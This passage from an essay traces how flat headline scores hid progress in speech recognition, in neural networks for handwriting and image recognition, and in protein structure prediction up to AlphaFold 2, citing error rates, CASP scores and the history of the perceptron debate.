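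Specialists objected within weeks. *Rest in Peas* (kmaclean, 2010), a thread on a speech software forum, quotes a reply from Jeff Foley of Nuance that an accuracy figure means nothing until someone defines the task. Dictation by one person into a good microphone was far more accurate than 80 per cent, and transcribing a conversation between people who ignore the machine was a separate problem. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, made a similar point in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. Systems with a narrow task, such as taking train reservations, got well over 90 per cent right. He added that DARPA had moved its money after the September 2001 attacks to a large project on interpreting foreign speech and text, and had not abandoned the field.

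These objections showed that speech recognition was useful, but they did little to refute Fortner's claim about conversation. The government's test results are stronger evidence against it. On a fixed test, the error rate fell by about a fifth between 2003 and 2004, partly because of a tenfold increase in data. Most of that drop came after the date when, according to Fortner, the rate stopped falling. He also wrote that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, but the last test was in 2004.

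Fortner would have been right to say only that conversational accuracy had hardly improved since about 2005 and that the standard method was close to exhausted. The people who built the systems would have agreed. But he went on to make a claim about the goal itself, based only on the failure of that one method. Pieraccini, who had no better evidence about the future, guessed that "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe". Two graduate students in Toronto had presented the beginnings of such a recipe five months before Fortner's essay.

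### Neural networks, twice

Part of the recipe dated from the 1990s, when Bourlard, Morgan and others built *hybrids*, which kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network. Bourlard and Morgan's *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition* explains how the two fit together. The network estimates the probability of each state given a frame, but the hidden Markov model requires the probability of the frame given each state. By Bayes' theorem, dividing each of the network's outputs by how common that state is gives this second probability, up to a factor that is the same for every state. For example, if the network gives 0.30 to a state that accounts for a tenth of all speech and 0.20 to one that accounts for a fiftieth, dividing gives 3 and 10, so the frame is better evidence for the rarer state.

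In several controlled tests, simple hybrids were at least as accurate as comparable standard systems and needed less memory and computing time. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues later tried a hybrid on broadcast news in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, and studied how network size should grow with the amount of training speech. Even so, most laboratories stayed with Gaussian mixtures. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) explains that the hybrids of the time had a single layer of units between input and output, and that their advantage was too small to challenge the standard method. Neither the computers nor the training procedures of the 1990s could handle many layers and large amounts of speech.

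In December 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, with their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, reported results for a network with several layers on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud. They measured the share of individual speech sounds the program got wrong, an intermediate step towards recognizing words. In 2011, *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, by Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft, applied the approach to telephone calls, a year before the neural network AlexNet won its image recognition contest. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton improved their TIMIT score again in 2012.

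| Test | Training speech | Older method | Neural network | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TIMIT, speech sounds, 2009 | About 3 hours | 24.4% | 23.0% | 6% |
| TIMIT, speech sounds, 2012 | About 3 hours | 24.4% | 20.7% | 15% |
| Switchboard calls from NIST's 2000 test, words, 2011 | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Other calls from NIST's 2003 test, words, 2011 | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |

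The older TIMIT figure is the best the Toronto group could find and dates from 1998. An improvement of 1.4 points after eleven years was easy to overlook, particularly on a test so small that many researchers doubted its results would carry over to real conversation.

Seide, Li and Yu compared their neural network with a standard system trained on the same 309 hours, which is the fair comparison that the F(P) argument calls for. Their result looks less dramatic against the best existing systems. Hinton and colleagues list an older system that reached 18.6 per cent on the 2003 calls with some 2,000 hours of training speech. The neural network had only matched it, but with less than a sixth of the data and almost none of the accumulated tuning. Someone watching the headline score in 2011 would therefore have seen little change, even though comparing the methods on the same data showed a clear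 improvement.

Seide, Li and Yu also examined why the hybrids of the 1990s had fallen short. On the Switchboard calls, a network with a single layer of hidden units got 22.6 per cent of the words wrong, barely better than the standard system's 23.6. A network of about the same total size, with its units spread over seven layers, got 17.1 per cent wrong before further tuning. Like the best standard systems, their networks also used separate states for the same sound next to different neighbours, more than nine thousand states in all. The simple hybrids had used one model for each sound wherever it occurred.

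The local-minimum argument therefore explains only part of the delay. Once computers were fast enough, the new networks beat a well-trained standard system almost immediately, even with features of the older kind, so nobody had to put up with years of worse results. In the 1990s there was no such quick win, and the way the field scored systems gave few people a reason to keep trying, though some did. Chen and colleagues, describing IBM's 2004 system, mentioned "increasingly successful" neural methods and suggested combining them with their own. Confidence among specialists at large rose later. Moore and Marxer (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, found it growing in 2015, several years after the turn to neural networks began.

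### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

IBM's error rate on Switchboard fell from 8.0 per cent in 2015 to 4.3 per cent by 2021, about the rate Lippmann gave for people. The comparison slightly favours the machines, because most speakers in the test recordings also appear in the training data. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026) reports error rates of 1.5 to 2 per cent for the best systems on clean recordings of people reading books aloud, close to the rate of mistakes in the reference transcripts.

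Harder recordings still cause trouble. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, one of the most accurate public models of mid-2025, gets 1.6 per cent of words wrong on clean reading and about 10 per cent on meetings and companies' earnings calls. In Tech Brew's *Why IBM says speech recognition is not a fully solved problem* (2025), George Saon, who leads IBM's speech research, names overlapping voices, unfamiliar accents and background noise as the main difficulties. IBM now uses large language models to supply context, so that a system can spell Jack Nicklaus's name in a conversation about golf. Pierce said people also guess from context, but when the sound is unclear, a program that does this may print a common word that nobody said. McDonald's spent nearly three years testing IBM's technology on drive-through orders and gave up in 2024. The system had to handle sirens, passengers chatting and customers ordering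 at the next booth.

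## How neural networks were judged before they had enough data and computing power

Most AI researchers had dropped neural networks twice before 2011, when the networks cut error rates on telephone speech by a third. The first time, in the late 1960s, nobody knew how to train more than one layer of weights. The second time, from the mid-1990s, researchers could train several layers but lacked the data and computing power to show how well such networks could work.

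### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, designed the best-known early network, the *perceptron*, in the late 1950s. In his hardware version, fixed wires connected 400 light sensors to 512 intermediate units, each joined to at most 40 sensors. The intermediate units fed eight output units, each of which switched on if the weighted total of its inputs passed a threshold. Training changed only the weights on these inputs, which is why people call the machine single-layer. Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of the weights could do a task, his training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

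Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, asked which tasks have such a setting at all. For a single unit wired directly to two inputs, the simplest task that has none is "exclusive or", or XOR, in which the unit should switch on when exactly one input is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *T*. The unit switches on when its total is greater than *T*, which gives four conditions:

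- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *T* is at least 0.
- With only the first input on, *a* must be greater than *T*.
- With only the second on, *b* must be greater than *T*.
- With both on, *a* + *b* must not be greater than *T*.

The second and third conditions together imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*T*. Because *T* is not negative, 2*T* is at least *T*, so *a* + *b* is also greater than *T*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so more training or a faster machine cannot help.

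One extra unit between input and output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to an output unit that also receives 1 from each active input and has a threshold of 0.5. With one active input, the total is 1 and the output switches on. With two, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and the output stays off.

Specialists already knew that single-layer networks had limits before Minsky and Papert analyzed them. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) points to a 1961 review that used XOR to illustrate these limits. Minsky and Papert's new results were about pictures. For example, they proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every point. On Rosenblatt's retina, that unit would have needed 400 connections instead of 40.

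Minsky and Papert also considered whether a perceptron can tell if a drawing is all in one piece when each intermediate unit takes input from only a small patch. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end joins them, but both changes together leave two pieces again. To classify the figure correctly after either change alone, the perceptron's total must rise past the threshold. No unit takes input from both ends, so making both changes adds both increases, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece. This is the same contradiction as in XOR, with the two ends of the drawing as the inputs.

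Even where suitable weights exist, they can be extremely large. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) goes through the proof that, for the odd-or-even task, the largest weight at least doubles with every point added to the picture. With only twenty points, it must be more than 500,000 times the gap between the totals that mean "odd" and "even". Minsky and Papert therefore had good reason to distrust small demonstrations. They wrote that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that larger machines and longer runs seldom helped much, which was a sound judgement about scale for the machines of the 1960s.

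### The conjecture about deeper networks

The theorems in *Perceptrons* do not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert discuss extending perceptrons to such networks in a short passage near the end of the book, where they give their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They present no proof and call confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

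Many readers treated the book's conjecture as if its theorems had proved it. Later, people made the reverse mistake of saying that the networks of the 1980s had refuted the whole book. In an online comment posted under his name, Minsky objected that a new training method could not refute the theorems, since nearly all of them concern whether suitable weights exist. He was right about that, but the later networks did refute the conjecture.

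In 1970, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block responded to the theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*. He pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, or which of the two spirals on the book's cover is in one piece. He argued that a model of human perception shouldn't be faulted for failing at the same tasks. Block also wrote that the single-layer machine was only meant as a first step, but he had no results from deeper networks as strong as the theorems.

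### How the debate closed

By 1969 most of the people who might have produced such results had left the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had spent years looking for a rule for training two-layer networks. Widrow told Olazaran in an interview more than twenty years later that they had tried repeatedly and never succeeded. Around 1965 the group turned to filtering signals, where its single-layer method was useful. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding for neural networks in 1966 and moved to robotics.

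Rosenblatt carried on with little money. His main backer was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who had worked there, recalled that it could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA preferred *symbolic AI*, which programs a computer with explicit rules for manipulating symbols. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites an estimate that a small circle of symbolic researchers at three universities received 75 per cent of the AI money that ARPA and the Air Force granted from 1964 to 1974. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

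Minsky later said that his and Papert's book had stopped several thousand papers' worth of perceptron research. The dates do not support this, although the book's main arguments had circulated for years before it appeared. Olazaran argues that these arguments did not force anyone to abandon neural networks as a whole, and that the field did so because symbolic AI had the money, the computers and the institutions. In a later article, Olazaran adds that the official history of the debate, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, was itself a result of symbolic AI becoming the established approach.

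This account explains convincingly how people came to treat a theorem about single-layer networks as a judgment on all neural networks, but it explains less well why Widrow left. He had funding and believed in deeper networks, but he gave up because he could not train them. Marshall Yovits, another official at the naval research office, doubted that more money would have changed much, because "the means of implementation were not there".

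### Backpropagation

Widrow struggled to determine which weights had caused a wrong answer. This is hard when units have a sharp threshold, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output but occasionally flips it. *Backpropagation* uses units whose output rises smoothly, so every small change in a weight has a small effect on the error.

After measuring the error on an example, the computer works backwards through the network to calculate how much each unit contributed to it. Suppose raising a weight by 0.01 would raise a hidden unit's output by 0.002, and the error rises half as much as that output. Raising the weight would then add 0.001 to the error, so the computer lowers the weight slightly. It adjusts every weight this way for each example.

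David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986, though Paul Werbos had described it in his 1974 thesis. The method needs only elementary calculus, and training a network to compute XOR takes very little computing power. For problems of that size, researchers in the 1960s lacked the idea. Faster computers would have let Rosenblatt build a larger perceptron, but he still would not have known how to train its intermediate units.

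Minsky and Papert had wondered whether someone would find a "powerful convergence theorem" for deeper networks, like Rosenblatt's for single-layer networks. Backpropagation had no such guarantee, since it can get stuck in a local minimum. It usually worked, but researchers held the lack of a guarantee against it in the next decade.

### The second loss of standing

In the 1990s the *support vector machine* became an attractive alternative to neural networks. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has a single best solution, which a computer can reliably find, and it works well with a few thousand examples. Neural networks took longer to train and depended on many choices that people learned to make by experience.

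The best dated evidence of the change comes from a 2003 paper by three Microsoft researchers, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* reports that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine learning conference, pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machine" were more likely to be. This doesn't prove prejudice, because the papers on neural networks may have been weaker, but an ambitious student would still have concluded that neural networks were a poor choice of topic.

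In an interview with CVPR Daily, a magazine for a computer vision conference, one vision researcher recalled hearing as a doctoral student that neural networks did not work and were best left alone. The researcher gave this account long after the event, when neural networks were known to work, so hindsight may have shaped it.

In early 2012, Yann LeCun of New York University, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, withdrew a paper from CVPR, the main conference in computer vision, and sent its organisers an angry letter that soon circulated online. By his account, the paper's system beat all published results on three standard tests, and the reviewers had faulted it for learning everything from the images. The details in the letter match *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which a machine learning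 conference accepted the same year. The letter gives only LeCun's side, but the second conference's decision supports it.

LeCun, who had a stake in the matter, later argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the field had abandoned neural networks for a decade because they lacked theoretical guarantees. He added that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

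Some funders kept supporting neural network research. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a programme under Hinton that paid for a small group of researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, to meet and collaborate. Neural networks had also lost standing only within machine learning, and engineers in other fields kept using them. By Cardon and colleagues' count of citations across all the sciences, work on neural networks overtook symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, just as machine learning specialists were losing interest in neural networks.

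Neural networks fell only slightly behind support vector machines at reading handwriting, and then regained the lead. The standard test, MNIST, has 60,000 images of single digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Simard and colleagues trained two kinds of network on it. In a *fully connected* network, every unit receives input from the whole layer below. A *convolutional* network moves small pattern detectors across the image and uses the same weights everywhere, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. Rosenblatt's perceptron could not do this, so learning to recognise a square on the left of its retina did not help it recognise one on the right.

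The researchers made more training data by distorting the images they had. Simple distortions shift, rotate or slant a digit, while elastic ones imitate the wobble of a hand. The table shows the share of test digits each method misclassified; the support vector machine result comes from another group.

| Method | Simple distortions | Elastic distortions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 0.6% | Not reported |
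| Fully connected network | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network | 0.6% | 0.4% |

With simple distortions, the support vector machine and the convolutional network tied. More varied data helped both networks, and the better one reached an error rate of 0.4 per cent, the lowest anyone had reported. Simard and colleagues also did better than similar experiments eight years earlier, and suggested this was partly because computers had become about thirty times faster. The gains were real, but they amounted to only twenty digits in ten thousand and were easy to dismiss as a peculiarity of handwriting.

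### Two learning curves that cross

A method that ties or loses on a small test may still win on a larger one if it improves faster than its rival. In a hypothetical example, one method relies on features designed by people, such as edge detectors. Its error starts low but can never fall below 20 per cent, because the features leave out information. The other method learns its own features, and its error starts higher but falls by 40 per cent with each tenfold increase in examples.

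| Training examples | Designed features | Learned features | Learned features, with a floor at 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 48% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 25% | 29% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.5% | 17% | 29% |

A researcher with 10,000 examples would find that designed features work far better than learned ones, and would be right to use them. But it would be a mistake to conclude that learned features are worse in general, because they match designed features at about 230,000 examples and outperform them at a million.

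Comparing slopes is better than comparing scores. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the learned features gained 32 points and the designed ones only 10. But in the last column, which has the same first two scores, the learned features never catch up, and nobody with only 10,000 examples could have told the two cases apart. A sceptic in 2003 therefore had good reason to doubt that neural networks would win on photographs, but not to be confident that they would lose.

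### Small contests in 2010 and 2011

In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland lowered the error rate on MNIST to 0.35 per cent. They used backpropagation to train a plain fully connected network on distorted digits. Researchers could have done the same in the 1980s, but training would have taken much longer. Cireşan's team shortened it by using a graphics processor, a chip developed for video games that performs many simple calculations at once. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber takes the record as a sign that better use of hardware had mattered more than better algorithms.

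The next year the laboratory entered convolutional networks in a contest to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They got about 0.5 per cent of the signs wrong, compared with an average of about 1.2 per cent for people and nearly 4 per cent for the best entry that did not use neural networks. The group also won a contest in reading handwritten Chinese characters. Specialists in general object recognition had some excuse for paying little attention to these results. Digits and traffic signs are flat, standardised shapes designed to be easy to tell apart, while an object such as a dog can face any direction and be partly hidden.

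### ImageNet in 2012

For years, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs gave each program at most about thirty training pictures per kind of object. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built by paying people online to label pictures, made a much larger test possible. Its annual contest, first held in 2010, supplied 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, or about 1,200 per category. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as correct if the right one was among them.

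Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students in Toronto, entered a convolutional network in the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers, five of them convolutional. Training took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. They enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of the images. During training, they also switched off half the units at random in two of the layers so that the network could not rely too heavily on any one unit.

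| Entry | Method | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 winner | Designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 winner | Designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 runner-up | Designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 winner, contest images only | Convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| 2012 winner, with extra ImageNet images | Convolutional networks | 15.3% |

The winning entries averaged several networks. A comparison on identical images gave a similar result. On the 2010 test set, the Toronto network had an error rate of 17.0 per cent, while the best published result with designed features was 25.7 per cent.

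Between 2010 and 2011, the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by 2.4 points. The 10.5-point drop in 2012 equaled a little over four years of progress at that pace, which put it about three and a half years ahead of the trend. If the error rate is instead assumed to fall by a constant proportion each year, the 2012 result was about five years ahead. Both figures fit AI Impacts' finding for AlexNet, the 2012 winner, but both rest on the same two years of earlier data.

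A vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues recalled that, at the workshop announcement that October, the leading specialists objected that such a thing could not work, and someone asked LeCun whether these networks were really different from those of the 1980s. "Nope, they're exactly the same," LeCun reportedly answered. The story is secondhand and colourful, and its error rates are slightly off. The design was nearly the same, but the network had about a thousand times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 digit reader and twenty times as many training images, each far larger.

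Researchers still had little understanding of why convolutional networks worked. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) argued that without this understanding, they could improve the networks only by trial and error. The specialists who had asked for explanations in October 2012 had lost the contest, but their concern was still valid.

### General methods or lucky hardware

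In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton offers one explanation for the misjudgement. Computing gets cheaper every year, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. They therefore choose what works best at the current scale, which is to build their own knowledge of the problem into their programs. This helps at once and is satisfying, but the gains later run out, and more general methods that use extra computing for search or learning overtake these programs. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech and vision.

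The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month that the celebrated general methods contain much human design. Convolution, for example, applies the same detectors across the whole image because its designers knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. In the handwriting results of 2003, convolution cut the error rate from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent, about as much as the elastic distortions did. Minsky and Papert had made a similar point in 1969, writing that significant learning "presupposes some significant prior structure". The single-layer perceptron was also a general learning method, but no realistic amount of computing could have overcome its limits. Sutton's rule explains well why the successful methods succeeded, but someone choosing between methods in advance also needs to know which can improve with scale.

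Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) puts more weight on luck. She argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and that its rivals may be no worse. Ordinary processors handle a few complicated instructions at a time, which suited symbolic AI. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications, and researchers had to wait for the games industry to pay for chips that do these in parallel. Hooker cites a 2012 Google network that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, a task that another team managed the next year with two cores and four graphics processors. Olazaran had made part of this argument in 1991, when he listed the serial digital computer among the factors that helped symbolic AI win.

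The timing is a problem for Hooker's account. Schmidhuber credits two researchers with running neural networks quickly on graphics processors in 2004, eight years before the ImageNet result, and the method's rivals could have used the same chips. Over those eight years, the chips became more powerful and the datasets larger. In 2004 nobody had a million labelled photographs to train on, and a network with 60 million weights would mostly have memorised a dataset with thirty pictures of each object.

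## How a flat headline score hid progress in protein structure prediction

Neural networks could not beat other methods at recognising images until people had labelled a million photographs. In protein structure prediction, by contrast, useful data accumulated throughout the stall, but for years nobody knew how to extract much from it. When researchers found a way, an intermediate score began to climb, several years before the success that made the news.

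A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the *sequence*, quickly and cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment often took years. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) compares about 180,000 structures known from experiments with some 200 million known sequences. The number of known structures was less than 0.1 per cent of the number of known sequences, down from 2 per cent in 2004. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown decades earlier that a protein's sequence determines its shape, so in principle a computer could predict the shape from the sequence.

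### A blind test every two years

Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well programs predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters are about to solve, or have solved but not yet made public. They release only the sequences, and research groups send back predicted structures within about three weeks. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which group made each prediction.

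CASP's headline score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbours in the chain are about four ångströms apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent scores 60. The organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, give rules of thumb for scores up to 75 in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2019). In their report of the same title on the next round (2021), they put the limit set by experimental error at about 90.

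| GDT_TS | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| 20 to 30 | No better than a random structure |
| About 50 | The overall fold is right |
| About 75 | Many atomic details are right |
| About 90 | As close as experimental error usually allows |

Scores used to depend heavily on whether the protein had a relative of known structure. Related proteins tend to keep the same shape long after their sequences have diverged, so a program can copy the relative's structure, called a *template*, and adjust it. According to Pearce and Zhang, this can bring the backbone of the chain within about 1 ångström of the real structure if more than half of the amino acids match. When fewer than 30 per cent match, accuracy drops sharply. The adjustments added little at first. Before 2006, CASP's assessors drew "the disappointing conclusion" that no prediction was significantly closer to the real structure than its template.

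Without a template, a program had to search a vast number of possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy, using rough formulas for the forces between atoms. This worked mainly for small proteins.

### Ten flat years and a moving target

In *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments*, Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult (2014) compared the 2012 round with the one held ten years earlier. They wrote that overall backbone accuracy "appears little changed in the last decade", and they detected no recent improvement in predictions made without a template. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds prediction programs and entered the 2018 round, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) that for roughly ten years before 2012 "the curve was basically flat".

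The organisers called their result puzzling because programs had become much better at modelling the parts of a protein that no single template covers. They suggested that the growing database of known structures had made it harder to pick the best template, and that the test proteins had become harder to model as experimenters moved on to larger and more unusual ones. They warned that the flat results for proteins modelled without templates might also reflect changes in which proteins were chosen.

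*Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, an assessment of the 2018 round, describes how the test can become harder as programs improve. Assessors score large proteins in pieces, and they divide them partly by checking whether any group placed two pieces correctly relative to each other. As programs get better at this, the pieces tend to become larger and more complex. Speech recognisers are tested on the same Switchboard recordings from year to year, so a flat error rate means that they have stopped improving. A flat CASP score can also mean that programs improved about as fast as the test became harder.

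Assessors can distinguish better methods from easier proteins by running an old program on new proteins. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* does this for the 2024 round with ColabFold, a program that had changed little since 2022. On a stricter version of the score, ColabFold rose from 64.7 to 72.2, so the proteins had probably become easier. The best result rose less, from 71.6 to 77.4, so the best entrants' lead over ColabFold shrank from 6.9 points to 5.2.

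Given the organisers' caution, the true pace of progress between 2002 and 2012 is uncertain, but it was slow by later standards. According to CASP's website, backbone accuracy for proteins with templates improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the ten years before.

### How mutations reveal which amino acids touch

Since 1996, CASP has also scored an intermediate task, predicting which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Two amino acids count as touching if a particular carbon atom in one lies within 8 ångströms of its counterpart in the other. Assessors consider only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain, because these are the most informative about the fold. They score each program's most confident predictions, one for every five amino acids, so a protein of 150 amino acids has 30 scored pairs. A precision of 20 per cent means that six of those pairs really touch, and 70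 per cent means that 21 do.

Evidence of which amino acids touch in the folded protein comes from evolution. Suppose a bulky amino acid at position 20 fits against a small one at position 95. If a mutation also puts a bulky one at position 95, the two no longer fit and the protein may stop working, unless a second mutation puts a smaller one at position 20. Organisms with the mismatched pair leave fewer descendants, so most surviving versions of the protein have one bulky and one small amino acid at these positions. Researchers therefore line up the sequences of related proteins, one to a row, and look for pairs of columns that change together.

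Early programs examined each pair of columns separately, which produced false contacts. Suppose position B touches both A and C, while A and C lie far apart. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even though they don't touch. A real contact elsewhere with a correlation of 0.5 would rank below this false one.

The remedy is to calculate how strongly A and C still vary together among sequences in which B is the same. For three positions, this is the *partial correlation*:

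partial correlation of A and C = (AC − AB × BC) / √((1 − AB²) × (1 − BC²))

AC is the ordinary correlation between A and C, and likewise for the other pairs. The numerator is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the false contact disappears. The same calculation for A and B, allowing for C, gives about 0.62, so the real contact remains. A real protein has many possible intermediaries for every pair, and twenty amino acids can occur at each position, so the newer programs estimate all the direct links at once. Kryshtafovych and colleagues identified this as the key advance behind the 2016 results.

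The calculation needs many sequences. A chain of 150 amino acids contains 11,175 pairs of positions, and with only a few relatives to compare, many pairs will seem to change together by chance. Buchan and Jones (2017) report in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12* that their program's top predictions were all right for two sections of one protein with nearly 1,500 distinct relatives, but only 4 per cent were right for a protein with two distinct relatives.

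Neither more data nor better statistics helped on its own. The organisers' 2021 report found no significant improvement in contact prediction between 2000 and 2014, despite huge growth in the number of known sequences. Several groups published methods for removing indirect correlations in 2011 and 2012, but according to *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction in CASP10*, the newest of these did not take part in the 2012 round. This was probably because none of that round's 114 proteins had enough known relatives. CASP therefore recorded a precision of about 20 per cent in 2012, although a better method already existed for proteins from large families. At that point, only someone who read the research papers could have noticed the change.

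### The contact score and the headline score

The table sets the best contact predictions beside the headline score for proteins without templates.

| Round | Precision of contact predictions | GDT_TS without a template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | About 20% | Little changed for a decade |
| 2014 | 27% | Barely higher |
| 2016 | 47% | 52.9 on average |
| 2018 | 70% | 65.7 on average |
| 2020 | No noticeable change | About 85 for the hardest proteins |

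Kryshtafovych and colleagues count the 2014 round as part of the plateau at around 20 per cent, while CASP's website gives 27 per cent for that year. The climb afterwards is steep with either figure.

Part of the rise between 2014 and 2016, however, came from the choice of proteins. Buchan and Jones's 2014 program scored 27 per cent that year. When they ran it on most of the 2016 proteins, it scored 43.6 per cent, against 45.5 per cent for their new version. The old program gained more than sixteen points with no change in design, because sequence databases had grown and more of the test proteins belonged to very large families. Only the larger databases are real progress, since they also help with proteins outside the contest, and the comparison does not isolate their share of the gain.

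The rise in 2018 is better evidence because the organisers found that the test proteins resembled known structures about as closely as in the previous two rounds. They credited the improvement to deep neural networks, which had already succeeded with photographs. The networks treat the table of all pairs as an image, with one pixel per pair, and learn from known structures what a true map of contacts looks like. They also need fewer relatives, often only a few dozen.

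Specialists disagree about when the headline score began to rise. The organisers wrote in 2021 that the contact predictions of 2016 were still too imprecise to affect the predicted structures much. But AlQuraishi compared the average scores of each round's best groups on proteins without templates, and found that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as the gain from 2016 to 2018. He warned that the difficulty of the proteins varies between rounds. If he was right, the headline score was already rising by 2016, and the flat curve hid progress mainly in the few years before then.

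Press coverage of the turn came about two years late. The 2018 gain became international news, but AlQuraishi remarked that the equal gain two years earlier had "generated few if any headlines", even though it was arguably harder to achieve from a lower starting point. He attributed much of the difference to the publicity operation of the company that won in 2018.

### AlphaFold in 2018

That company was DeepMind, a Google-owned AI laboratory, and its program was AlphaFold. Earlier programs predicted only whether two amino acids touch, but AlphaFold's network estimated the probability of each of a range of distances between them. For example, it might give a pair a 70 per cent chance of being about 8 ångströms apart and a 20 per cent chance of being about 10. AlphaFold turned these probabilities into a penalty for each pair that was lowest at the most likely distance, then adjusted the whole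 chain in small steps until the total penalty stopped falling. DeepMind had started with more elaborate folding methods and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

Other groups already had most of AlphaFold's parts. Jinbo Xu had published a deep network for predicting contacts in 2016, and a few weeks before the 2018 results he posted a paper on predicting distances. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a more sophisticated folding procedure but used it with yes-or-no contact predictions. AlQuraishi thought that combining Xu's distance predictions with Zhang's folding procedure might have rivalled AlphaFold. Nobody had done this, because the groups competed and kept their methods secret until each CASP ended.

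He estimated AlphaFold's advance at about 1.8 times the average gain per round since 2012. That is 3.6 years of progress in two years, so by AI Impacts' method the discontinuity was only about a year and a half. The same advance would look much larger if measured against the flat decade before 2012.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

Two years later DeepMind entered a redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, which made almost all of the best predictions. Those best predictions typically scored from about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest. Scores reached 90 or more for roughly two-thirds of the 96 proteins and protein sections assessed. The organisers considered the problem solved for single proteins with a definite shape.

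Earlier programs reduced the aligned sequences to a table of correlations, which they passed to a network. AlphaFold 2 gives the network the sequences themselves. The network uses attention, the technique that had improved machine translation, to give more weight to the most informative sequences and positions. It repeatedly uses its current estimate of the structure to reinterpret the sequences, then uses the sequences to improve the estimate. Its last stage calculates the positions of the atoms directly, so training can adjust the entire network to reduce errors in the finished structure. AlphaFold 2 also estimates the likely error in each amino acid's position.

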